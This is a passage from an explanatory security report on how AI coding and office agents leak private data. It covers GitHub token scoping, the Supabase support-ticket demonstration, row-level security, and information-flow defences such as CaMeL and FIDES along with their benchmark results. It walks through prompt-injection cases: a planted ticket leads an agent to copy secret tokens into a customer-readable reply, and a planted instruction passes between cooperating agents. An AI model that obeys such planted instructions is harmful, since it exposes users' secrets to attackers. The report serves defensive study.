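flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, a scornful reply on another security blog, took this as proof that Invariant had found a careless setting and called it a critical vulnerability. The title refers to role-based access control, an old and ordinary way to assign permissions. For a task that needs only one repository, the criticism is fair. But some tasks need more. If the Pacman game also had a private repository for its server code, a developer fixing a bug that affects both would need a token for both, and a planted issue could again get the server code into a public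 pull request. Her salary, in a third repository, would be safe. A limited token reduces what an agent can leak to what the task requires, which is a large improvement on everything she owns, but it can't separate the private data the task needs from the public place where the task has to write.

Many people also don't set up limited tokens. Beurer-Kellner, replying to critics on Hacker News, agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but argued that people want general agents without having to grant access one repository at a time. Another participant imagined users giving up when faced with 20 or 30 separate permissions and creating a classic token with access to everything, and someone else replied that this had happened to them. These are anecdotes, but GitHub's documentation makes them plausible. *Managing your personal access tokens* lists several things that fine-grained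 tokens can't do, such as cover several organisations at once or contribute to a public repository where the user isn't a member. Someone who contributes to other people's open-source projects therefore needs a classic token, and unless she picks `public_repo`, the token will probably give access to her private repositories as well.

An agent whose token is limited to private repositories can still post to public ones. Haulos, in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, describes a security test of a sandbox he develops for coding agents. He had given the agent a token for two repositories, issued through a GitHub App (a registered program with its own permissions). The agent still opened an issue in a third, public repository, because GitHub lets any authenticated account do so. So even if the owner of the Pacman account had given Claude access to only one private repository,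 its contents might still have leaked through a public issue elsewhere. This may depend on the type of token, since GitHub says that fine-grained personal tokens have read-only access to other public repositories.

### One repository per session

Invariant's other rule leaves the token alone and restricts the session, meaning one continuous run of the agent. Let $r(c)$ be the owner and name of the repository in a tool call $c$. If the agent makes the repository calls $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ in that order, the rule blocks

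$$c_j \quad \text{if} \quad r(c_j) \neq r(c_i) \ \text{ for some } i < j$$

In the Pacman case, Claude's first call lists the issues in the Pacman repository. Its next call tries to read a different, private repository, so the software that enforces the rule blocks it. This prevents the leak, even though the token would have allowed the call. The owner doesn't have to choose a repository in advance, because the first call determines which one Claude can use.

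A repository is a sensible unit for such a rule. People who can read a private repository can generally read all its code and issues, so an agent that copies text from a file into a comment there reveals nothing new to them. In a public repository, the code and issues are already public.

The rule checks only calls listed as repository calls, and compares only the repositories those calls name. A search across everything the owner can see names no single repository, yet its results might include the names of private projects, which were among the data leaked in the demonstration. If the owner has a copy of a private repository on her laptop and the agent can open local files, the agent can read the code without calling GitHub. The agent might also save notes about a private repository in one session and read them in the next, while working on a public one. Kemmerer's matrix likewise missed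 any operation that nobody had listed.

Invariant presented the rule as a way to improve security without reducing capability. It had a commercial interest in that view because it sold the kind of tools it recommended. Its Guardrails product enforces such rules, and MCP-scan monitors an agent's connections. DevClass noted the promotion and added that such tools aren't a complete fix. Invariant also complained that ordinary token permissions are rigid, but its own rule is more rigid for any task that involves two repositories. The following tasks are invented but ordinary, and the limited token in each covers only the repositories involved.

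| Task | Direction of the data | Limited token | One repository per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an issue about a public game from the game's own code | Public to public | Allows it | Allows it |
| Read a public library's release notes, then update private code that uses the library | Public to private | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Fix the same bug in two public repositories | Public to public | Allows it | Forbids it |
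| Rename a function in one private repository and update another that the same team reads | Private to private, same readers | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Report a bug found in private code to the company's own public library | Private to public | Allows it | Forbids it |

Only the last task moves private data to a wider audience. The session rule forbids that task and three harmless ones, while the limited token permits all five. The star-property would better separate the harmful task from the harmless ones, since it lets a program read something public and then write somewhere private. A developer could get around the session rule by running two sessions and carrying the results between them herself. For the bug report, that might be an advantage, because she would see what was about to become public.

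GitHub built a version of the rule into its Copilot cloud agent, which works on coding tasks in the background. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can change only the repository named at the start of a task and, by default, can read only that repository. An administrator can let it read other repositories but not change them. If the task is in a public repository and the agent can also read a private one, it can copy private code into its pull request without changing a second repository.

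## Database rows and support tickets, June to September 2025

In the Pacman case, Claude had to move data from a private repository to a public one. Many small applications, however, keep everything in one database, which may have one table for customers' support messages and another for the company's keys to other services. Limiting an agent to one project doesn't help there, because both tables belong to the same project.

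In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated a leak between two such tables. The demonstration used Supabase, a service that hosts databases for application developers on the open-source system PostgreSQL (Postgres). Supabase's MCP server lets an agent query and change these databases. General Analysis used the agent built into Cursor, a code editor.

### The ticket and the tokens

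The example application was a customer support system. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, which replays the attack against a defence, names its three tables: `support_tickets`, `support_messages` and `integration_tokens`. The tokens were secret keys that no customer should see. The leak, as Willison describes it, went as follows:

1. The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for Cursor's agent. They asked it to read the token table and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
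2. A developer asked the agent to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent read the attacker's ticket along with the others.
4. The agent read `integration_tokens` and inserted what it found into `support_messages`, as a new row on the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opened the ticket and read the tokens.

The developer's request didn't require the agent to read tokens or write anything. The agent could do both because it worked as `service_role`. A Postgres role is an account with its own permissions, and Supabase's *Postgres Roles* says this one has elevated access that bypasses row-level security. Supabase intends it for a company's own servers, and its *Securing your data* tells developers never to put a service-role key in code that runs in a customer's browser. Nobody had broken that rule, since the agent ran on the developer's side, but the agent was taking instructions from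 a customer.

### How row-level security works

Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide, row by row, what each user may read or write. Suppose that Priya and Tom are customers of the same online shop, that Tom is the attacker, and that `support_messages` looks like this:

| Row | Ticket | Customer | Author | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | Priya | Priya | Asks why an invoice went to her old address |
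| 2 | 501 | Priya | Staff | Confirms her new address |
| 3 | 502 | Tom | Tom | Contains instructions for an AI agent |

The database stores the customer as an account number in a column called `customer_id`. The shop wants customers to use their own tickets and nobody else's, so its developer writes a rule called a policy:

```sql
create policy "Customers use their own tickets"
on support_messages for all
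to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = customer_id )
with check ( (select auth.uid()) = customer_id );
```

Supabase gives the `authenticated` role to anyone who has logged in, and `auth.uid()` returns that person's account number. The `using` line limits which existing rows the person can see, change or delete. The `with check` line limits which rows they can add and what a changed row may contain. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that, for reading, the policy works like a condition added to every query. If Tom asks for all the messages, he gets only row 3.

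Before applying any policy, Postgres checks the role's grants, which determine whether the role can read, add, change or delete rows in the table at all. On existing Supabase projects, a new table in the standard `public` schema grants all of these by default, even to visitors who haven't logged in, so access depends mostly on the policies. If a table has row-level security on but no policy, ordinary users see no rows in it, which is the right setting for `integration_tokens`.

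The leak adds a fourth row to `support_messages`, with ticket 502, customer Tom, and the list of tokens as the message. The policy correctly lets Tom read the row, because it is part of his ticket. Row-level security compares the row's account number with the reader's, but does not track where the row's text came from. The star-property would have blocked the agent's write, given suitable labels.

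Tansive points out that the attacker could delete the message after reading it. The policy above would allow this because it covers every operation. If the policy let customers only read and add messages, the tokens would at least remain in the ticket for someone at the shop to find.

### The same request with three credentials

The table below shows what happens to the developer's request under three different database credentials. It assumes that the model always obeys Tom's instructions, so only permissions can stop the leak. It also assumes that `support_tickets` has a policy like the one above, and that the read-only user can see every row, as a developer looking for a bug would want.

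| Credential | List the latest tickets | Read the tokens | Add a message to ticket 502 | What Tom learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `service_role` | Works | Works | Works | The tokens |
| Tom's own login | Returns only ticket 502 | Returns no rows | Works | Nothing new |
| Read-only user | Works | Works | Fails | Nothing through the database |

With Tom's login, Postgres returns an empty result instead of an error when the agent tries to read the tokens, so the agent can still add a message to the ticket but has no tokens to put in it. With Priya's login, the agent wouldn't see Tom's instructions. However, the developer wanted a list of everyone's tickets and gets only one ticket. A customer's own role suits a chatbot that helps one customer at a time, but not a member of staff. Supabase has a separate MCP server for connecting an application's own users.

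With the read-only user, the write fails. The developer gets the full list, and Tom gets no reply. But the agent has read the tokens, so they are now in the model's input and perhaps in the developer's chat window. The tokens could still reach Tom if the agent had another way to send or write data.

One compromise is to give the agent a staff role that can read every ticket and post replies but has no access to `integration_tokens`. This protects the tokens but not other customers' messages. If Tom asked for those messages, the agent could copy Priya's new address from ticket 501 into ticket 502, since the role can read one and write to the other. A GitHub token limited to a few repositories has the same weakness.

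### Supabase's response

Supabase first changed its documentation to encourage read-only use and began wrapping query results in an instruction not to follow commands found in the data. It then tested the wrapping on weaker models, which are more likely to follow planted instructions. One of its engineers reported that the published attacks stopped working after these changes, even against Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The engineer also complained that General Analysis hadn't followed Supabase's process for reporting vulnerabilities.

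The same engineer called the changes mitigations and said that private data in any database remained at risk, because prompt injection was still unsolved. This caution was justified, because a test on published attacks shows only that those attacks fail. Supabase's server is open source, so an attacker can read the warning and write a new attack to get around it. The warning is also only more text in the model's input, so it cannot block a query the model issues.

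Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), published that September, went further. Supabase had also tried models that classify content as dangerous, and concluded that these guardrails reduced the risk without eliminating it. It mainly advised developers never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, meaning the live data of real customers, and to use a development database, a separate branch or an anonymised copy instead. In the shop's case, the agent could then follow Tom's instructions in full, but the tokens it posted would be made up.

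The post admits that many people don't work this way. Its author at first disputed the demonstration's setup, then accepted that "vibe coders", who build applications largely by telling an AI what they want, often develop on the production database and have no security team to object. The advice is sound, but the people most exposed to this leak are also the least likely to have a second database.

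Supabase rejected the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. It said row-level security remained fully enforced, but conceded that the server in the demonstration had a higher level of privilege. The dispute is mostly about wording, because the database does enforce the policies but exempts `service_role`, which the agent was using.

Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. A leak could go unnoticed, however, because a leaked token would look like an ordinary staff reply in a support ticket, and the person who filed the ticket might delete it.

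### Defaults in 2026

In October 2025 Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version of the MCP server. Developers connect to it through a single web address and choose settings such as read-only mode by adding parameters to the end. In July 2026 Supabase recommended read-only mode "by default" in its notes for the server, but developers had to switch it on themselves. Without any parameters, the address allowed writes and gave access to every project in the developer's organisation.

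This matters less if the tool that generates the address adds the safe settings. The sample configuration that Willison quoted in July 2025 was read-only and limited to one project, and according to the 2026 notes, addresses from Supabase's dashboard and documentation come with the parameters filled in. But *Supabase MCP Server*, an October 2026 copy of the documentation for the cloud service run by Snap, Snapchat's parent company, shows a generated address with neither setting. Supabase's own page may have different defaults. A developer can check whether an address is read-only by looking for `read_only=true` in it.

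The October version describes a newer safeguard in which the server asks for confirmation before running destructive SQL (the language of database queries). This probably wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the agent only added a row. According to the documentation, other SQL runs without this confirmation, and some programs answer the request automatically. Cursor and similar programs also ask the user to approve each tool call, unless the user has turned that off.

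The advice about production data has also softened. In May 2026 Supabase told developers not to connect the server to production. In the October version, it tells them to do so only when the task requires it, with read-only mode, one project and the narrowest query that will answer the question. For unattended routines, it advises developers to approve only read-only tools in advance, and to have the routine stop and make a recommendation when a write seems necessary. The new advice fits how people work better, but it makes read-only mode much more important.

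### What read-only access leaves open

Some servers enforce read-only access badly. Node.js Security's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* examines a small server, unrelated to Supabase, that accepted any query beginning with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. Such a query can also call functions, including Postgres functions that disconnect other users or reload the database's settings. The maintainer replied that it was only a teaching example. Node.js Security recommends restricting permissions inside the database instead of inspecting the query's text. Supabase's read-only mode does this by running every query as a user without write permission.

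Even a read-only database user may be able to write data by calling a function. A Postgres function normally runs with the permissions of whoever calls it, so a read-only user can't use one to insert a row. But PostgREST's *Database Authorization* describes an option called SECURITY DEFINER, which makes a function run with its owner's permissions. Suppose the shop has a function of this kind that posts automatic replies to tickets. It could become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because a read-only agent that is allowed to call it could use it to post the tokens. Making the whole transaction read-only would prevent this.

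PostgreSQL's documentation warns about built-in roles that can write files or run programs on the database server. These roles bypass the database's permission checks when they open files, so a user who holds one isn't read-only, even if its table permissions only allow reading. An administrator who wants to know what a supposedly read-only agent can change has to check the functions it can call and the roles it holds, as well as its table permissions. Kemmerer's matrix would work well for this, with a column for each function.

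Read-only mode also covers only Supabase's server, where it disables the other tools that make changes, including one that deploys code. If the developer has connected Cursor to GitHub, the agent can still read the tokens from the database and post them in a public issue. It could do the same in a help desk such as Jira if customers can read the comments.

The larger difficulty is that development work requires changing the database. An agent building the shop's refund page may have to add a column to a table and fill it with test data. In read-only mode, it can only suggest the change for the developer to make. A development database is better for such work because the agent can change anything in it and the database contains nothing worth stealing, provided its tokens are fake too. It is less useful when a bug appears only with real data, such as one customer's oddly formatted address.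 The developer then needs to read production data but can usually write the fix elsewhere.

### Separating the tickets from the queries

Another proposal divides the work between two models so that neither sees both the tickets and the database. A reader model processes the tickets without database tools, and ordinary code checks information before passing it to or from a query model, which uses the database but never sees a ticket. Supabase's September post recommends one such design, CaMeL, to developers who control the whole agent. Users generally can't build this in Cursor because it puts everything into one conversation.

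In the shop, the reader model might reduce each ticket to its number and one of eight categories, such as "billing" or "delivery", with code rejecting any other output. Tom can still trick the reader model into choosing the wrong category, but that gives him only three bits of influence over the query model, and none of the categories is a request for the token table.

Real support work soon requires the code to pass on more than a category. If it also passes on an invoice number so that the query model can look up the invoice and reply, Tom could enter Priya's number. If the query runs with staff permissions, the reply will give him her invoice, even though both models followed their instructions. The shop can prevent this by running the lookup with Tom's permissions, so that row-level security hides Priya's invoice and the lookup returns nothing. It needs this policy as well as the separate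 models, which only keep Tom's instructions away from the database.

Free text is harder to handle. If the reader model summarizes each ticket for the query model, the summary may include Tom's instructions. A developer fixing a bug often needs the customer's own description of it, so the design suits routine support better than the work people do in Cursor.

Tansive, an open-source tool for controlling agents, takes a simpler approach that does work in Cursor. Its developer set up three connections to the same Supabase server, each with its own rules, and a script that checks every query before it runs:

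| Connection | Access to tickets and messages | Access to tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Support engineer | Yes | No |
| App developer | Yes | No |
| DevOps engineer | May not read tables with customers' text | Yes |

The support engineer's connection can use only the two support tables, while the app developer's can use everything except the tokens. In a replay of the attack, the script blocked the app developer's query for the tokens. The DevOps connection could read the tokens but not the messages. The script's developer says ordinary Postgres roles could enforce the same limits in this case.

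The published settings are looser than that description. They stop the DevOps connection from reading `support_messages` but let it read `support_tickets` and edit existing messages. If customers write the titles of their tickets, Tom could put his instructions in a title, and the agent would again have the tokens and a place to write them. The user switches connections with a toggle in Cursor. If the agent reads Tom's message as a support engineer and she then switches in the same conversation, the message is still in the model's input when the agent gains access to the tokens. To prevent this, she would have to start a new conversation each time she switched.

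## Checking who can read the destination before writing, 2025 to 2026

Tokens, database roles and separate connections set what an agent may read and write before it starts work, but they cannot express a rule such as "post in public, but not anything from this file". Information-flow control can express such a rule. Software labels each piece of data, keeps the label when the agent copies or combines the data, and compares it with the destination just before a write. The star-property used clearance levels for this, and the versions for agents can use lists of people instead.

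### How the check works

Each item $x$ has a reader set $R(x)$, which is everyone with permission to read it. If the agent makes something new, $y$, out of several items, only people who may read all of them may read the result:

$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

The agent may then write $y$ to a destination $d$ only if everyone who can read $d$ is in that set:

$$R(d) \subseteq R(y)$$

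*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats sets of readers as a lattice of the kind Denning described, in which data may move only to places with the same readers or a subset of them.

Suppose Nadia is the building firm's project manager. She prepares the bid with Owen, Ruth runs the site, and Leo is the electrical contractor. Nadia and Owen can read the bid spreadsheet. Nadia, Ruth and Leo share the site notes as a team document. The school has put its plans online, where anyone can read the comments. The table shows where Nadia's assistant could write, depending on which data it used.

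| What the assistant used | Who may read the result | Bid spreadsheet | Site notes | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid spreadsheet | Nadia, Owen | Yes | No | No |
| Site notes | Nadia, Ruth, Leo | No | Yes | No |
| An existing public comment | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bid spreadsheet and site notes | Nadia | No | No | No |

The last row shows the leak from Tuesday morning. The summary draws on both documents, so only Nadia may read it, and the software won't save it where Ruth and Leo can read it. Leo's paragraph may still cause the model to include the price, but the check doesn't depend on why the model included it. Costa and colleagues write that this rule limits the effect of prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. For example, Leo could still get the assistant to fill the site notes with nonsense.

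The same row shows that the rule also blocks harmless writes. The assistant can't save the summary in the bid spreadsheet because Owen isn't on the list for the site notes, although nobody at the firm would mind if he read them. The check uses the lists as they stand at the time of the write, so it can't account for readers added later.

### What CaMeL tracks

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" introduced CaMeL. Supabase recommended this design for keeping customers' tickets away from the model that queries the database. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* why separating the models isn't enough by itself.

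In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A privileged model plans the steps from the request alone, and a quarantined model without tools extracts the address from the notes. As with the invoice number in the support shop, text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the address, so the document could go to the attacker. Willison's earlier design had this flaw.

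CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, records which values came from which others, and tags each value with its source and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on every value the call would use, then allows the call, refuses it or leaves the decision to the user. The extracted address came from the notes, so the user has to approve the email unless they already trust that address.

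A tool's policy can check whether everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that blocks emailing private data to someone with no right to read it. For a tool that posts comments, the recipients would be everyone who can see the page.

### What FIDES tracks

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. Every message, tool argument and result has a confidentiality label, which can be the set of users allowed to read the data, and an integrity label, which records whether the data came from a trusted source. When the model proposes a tool call, ordinary code checks the labels before running it.

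The reader-set rule covers calls that send or write information. The integrity rule covers any call with serious consequences, such as a payment, and allows it only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it. For the site notes, the reader-set rule would keep the price from Leo, and the integrity rule would stop his paragraph from triggering a payment.

### After a private read

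Restrictions accumulate as an agent reads more, as they did on the secure computers of the 1970s. In an ordinary agent, every tool result goes into one conversation, and anything the model writes next might depend on any of it. The software therefore has to label each new output as readable only by people who are allowed to read everything in the conversation. After Nadia's assistant opens the bid spreadsheet, it can no longer reply to a neighbour's public comment, even to say thank you.

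CaMeL mostly avoids this because it labels individual values, and its planner writes the program without seeing any private data. If the program copies the bid into Nadia's diary and then posts a thank-you, the text of the thank-you comes from the program, so it carries no restriction.

FIDES reaches a similar result by hiding data from its planner. If a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can have a tool copy that variable into the diary without seeing the figure, and the conversation stays public. But if the model has to see the figure to choose its next step, it opens the variable, and the conversation takes on the spreadsheet's label.

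For such cases, FIDES lets the planner send a question to an isolated model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A policy may allow such a small answer where it would block free text. This works well if the agent needs only one answer, but 24 answers could reveal the whole bid, so the number of answers needs a limit too.

These features have had less testing than the rest of FIDES. In their benchmark runs, Costa and colleagues hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was private, and they left out the restricted answers. So the runs don't show how often hiding private data would let a harmless public write go ahead after a private read.

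### Who may release the data

If applied strictly, the rule would stop Nadia from submitting her bid because the school isn't on the spreadsheet's list. Somebody has to be able to widen the audience on purpose, which is called declassification.

In CaMeL, the user can approve a call that the policy would otherwise refuse. The CaMeL paper, in a passage Willison quotes, acknowledges that declassification and "user fatigue" make it hard to balance security with convenience. Someone who approves 30 harmless requests in a morning may not read the next one.

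FIDES can allow a release without prompting the user if only trusted text led to the decision. If Nadia types a request to send the bid to the school, and the planner has seen nothing else, the software can assume she wants the release. If Leo's paragraph was in the conversation, it refuses. This is called robust declassification, and it works well against planted instructions. It doesn't help if the model misreads Nadia's request and chooses the wrong folder, since no untrusted text is involved. A policy that also enforces the reader-set rule would catch that mistake, but it would also refuse the deliberate release.

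Some later systems use another model to handle the exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), ordinary code works out where the data is going, and a model checks the content before sensitive records reach a recipient the system doesn't know. *GIF* (2026) also tests using a language model to decide whether to allow a flow. The user gets fewer prompts, but the decision again depends on a model's judgement, and possibly on text an attacker wrote.

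None of these methods determines who has the authority to release a file. Owen is allowed to read the bid, but the firm may want only Nadia to send it out. A reader set doesn't record that difference, so the firm would need a second list of people who can declassify each file.

### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some with planted instructions. Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and 21 against FIDES with its checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, but Costa's team reviewed them by hand and rejected all three, bringing its count to zero.

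The cost was in completed tasks. The following figures are for GPT-4o with no attack under way.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Hiding data clearly helps when the checks are on, except in the travel suite. There, the checks rarely interfered with the ordinary agent, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But FIDES with GPT-4o lost nearly half the banking and Slack tasks compared with an agent that has no checks.

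The security result of zero is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's own AgentDojo attacks used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Many of the tasks were also lost for reasons unrelated to reader sets. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent.

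The original CaMeL paper says its approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's completion rate at 67%, citing that paper. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) later tested CaMeL on the banking suite with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With its policy checks on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks with each model. With the checks off, it completed 67% with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5.

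The checks made little difference to security in that test. CaMeL resisted every attack with them on, and only five of 622 attacks succeeded with them off, so separating the two models, or the models' own resistance, had already stopped nearly all of them. The checks are still useful because an attacker who knows the plan can target the data instead. AgentDojo therefore measures the checks' drawbacks better than their benefits.

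*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a similar drop in completed tasks under FIDES's policy. AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, with the benchmark's built-in defence, completed 83.7% of the tasks. Adding FIDES's policy reduced that to 33.2%, while adding the paper's own policy, which tracks where data came from, reduced it to 62.5%. The test used FIDES's rules without the planner that hides data, so it shows the effect of adopting the labels alone.

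### Leaks through choices, repetition and errors

A program can leak a secret without copying it. Suppose the assistant plans to fetch a public web page only if the bid is above £4 million. The request contains nothing private, so it passes a check of its contents, but anyone who can see the page's access log learns something about the bid. Tallam and Miller describe the same leak with a loop. If a program repeats a harmless request a secret number of times, anyone who can see the log can learn the number by counting the requests.

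The CaMeL paper acknowledges this kind of leak and, according to *PolicySniff* (2026), analyses requests that depend on a private condition, errors that change what the program visibly does next, and a leak that uses a clock. CaMeL has a strict mode for the first two, which treats whatever depends on a private condition as private too. In strict mode, the interpreter could refuse the request for the web page. The interpreter also gives programs no access to the clock used in the timing example. Strict mode makes the software refuse more harmless writes, because a public action that follows a private condition counts as private even when it reveals nothing useful.

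Costa and colleagues chose to leave such leaks open. FIDES aims at a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible states of the stored data that look the same to an outsider, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the steps the agent actually took. Then

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \ \Rightarrow\ g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means "looks the same to the outsider". If the steps stay the same, changing the bid changes nothing that Leo can see. But the bid may affect which steps the agent takes, and the property ignores that. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would come close to banning every public write after a private read.

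Garby and colleagues then found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it under a secret condition. If the program skips the change, the variable stays marked as public, although its unchanged value reveals the condition. An outsider can't easily exploit this because the plan must already contain a suitable branch, and planted text can't add one.

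The other leak is in the software around the interpreter. If a program fails, CaMeL has the planner try again, but this retry loop doesn't carry labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. CaMeL censors the loop's error messages to limit this known risk, but without a formal guarantee.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. Every value, including the conversation with the model, carries a label, and the retry loop runs inside the tracked system. They gave a computer-checked proof that changing a secret can't change what someone without access to it sees, except possibly by affecting whether the program finishes. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate when CaMeL's checks were on. Two of 1,296 attacks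 succeeded across three models. The agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and the model may mark chosen data as trusted when it writes the plan. Without that option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) moves the tracking into the type system, the part of a programming language that rejects invalid programs before they run. Its agents completed about as many tasks as CaMeL on all four AgentDojo suites without separating planning from execution. In the only recorded failure, an agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review recommending another. The policy allowed the quote because the reviews were public.

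### When one agent passes work to another

Labels are also easy to lose when data passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the CaMeL paper, tested a system in which a coordinating agent delegated work to a database agent and a messaging agent, all three running CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

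The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted data, so it didn't affect their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent both the message to Julie and the email to the outsider.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values separately and keeps the labels attached to the values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, so the constructed attack is better evidence of the flaw than these average rates. The tests ran without policies on the data, so they don't measure reader-set checks.

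The same thing could happen when a single agent saves a summary and rereads it the next day. Unless the storage platform keeps the label with the file, the agent's software has to work out the label again from the file's permissions, which may be wider than those of the original sources.

### Coarser rules: the Rule of Two and Chrome's origin sets

Meta's Agents Rule of Two depends only on how many of its three risky properties a session has, so it doesn't need reader sets. If a session has all three, Meta requires supervision by a person or "another reliable means of validation". A reader-set check might count as validation against leaks, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from making the agent delete something.

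An agent may also change its permissions partway through. In Meta's example, it starts with access to the web but not to private data, then permanently gives up external communication before it opens internal systems, so it can't send out the secrets it reads there. To prevent write-then-read leaks, the switch must also disable writing to shared documents and tickets. Otherwise, Nadia's assistant could still save the price in the site notes.

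The rule is easy to apply because a developer can do it by listing an agent's tools. It is also cruder than a reader-set check, since it can require supervision even when the assistant writes only to a folder that nobody but Nadia can open. Meta accepts that some useful agents won't fit the rule, such as one that works in the background, where stopping for approval would be disruptive.

Google designed a different separation for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins, which are roughly websites. The agent may read sites in the read-only set. On sites in the read-writable set, it may also act, for example by clicking or typing. Software that never sees untrusted web content decides which sites the task needs. An agent collecting ingredients from a recipe site could then fill a basket on a supermarket's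 website, but couldn't open the user's bank website.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They showed one site stealing data from another, from start to finish, only in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. In Chrome, they found that such a theft would be possible if a planted instruction worked. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Google's account from August 2026, Berschadski repeats that Chrome limits the agent to relevant sites, but doesn't mention a separate read-only set.

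Even the full design would give Nadia little protection. Her spreadsheet and the site notes are on the same website, so an agent allowed to write there can copy one into the other. GitHub also serves private code and public comments from one site. Origin sets protect the bank from the recipe site, but they can't distinguish between two documents on the same site that have different readers. Chrome has other protections that may help, including a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal and a pause for confirmation before the agent sends a message. Google also says that an employee's agent can't reach data the employee can't, but that limit wouldn't prevent this leak because Nadia is allowed to read the bid.

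| Method | What it tracks | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Source and readers of each value | Research; it partly inspired Chrome's model that checks actions |
| FIDES | Trust and readers of each message, argument and result | Research, with a public tutorial |
| Rule of Two | Three properties of a session | Published advice with hypothetical examples |
| Chrome's origin sets | Sites where the agent may read or act | In use, at first in a simpler form |

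### Whether labels cost too much

A practical drawback of reader sets is that somebody has to keep them correct. The CaMeL paper concedes that users must write and maintain its policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him nervous, because he struggles with them himself. Tallam and Miller point out that each CaMeL tool has its own policy function, so a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend a central place for common rules, such as a rule that files may be shared only inside the company.

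Researchers often guess who the readers are instead of checking. *GIF* assigns labels by rules of thumb and notes that earlier systems did the same. Costa and colleagues suggest taking an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. A list that leaves out readers is safe for the source of a leak, because it only makes the software refuse more writes, but it is dangerous for the destination. If the software counts a mailing list as one reader when 200 people receive it, the check may approve a leak to all of them.

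A label also has to cover the right amount of text. If Nadia's spreadsheet includes the school's public address, a single label for the whole file makes the address as secret as the price. Labelling each cell would fix this but take far more work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open problem how to choose which parts of a model's input to label.

Computing time is a smaller objection, at least for CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL's version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, while FIDES's added 29.6 times because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

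The case against labels is weakest where a platform already records who can read each file. Google Drive does, so the agent's software could look up the readers of both the source and the destination instead of having Nadia list them. That would have stopped Tuesday's leak, and checking only this kind of write would not affect most of her assistant's other work. The check would still depend on how carefully people share files. If someone had opened the spreadsheet to anyone with the link, the software would treat the bid as public and let the assistant post it anywhere.

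## Documents, calendar events and cloud storage, 2025 to 2026

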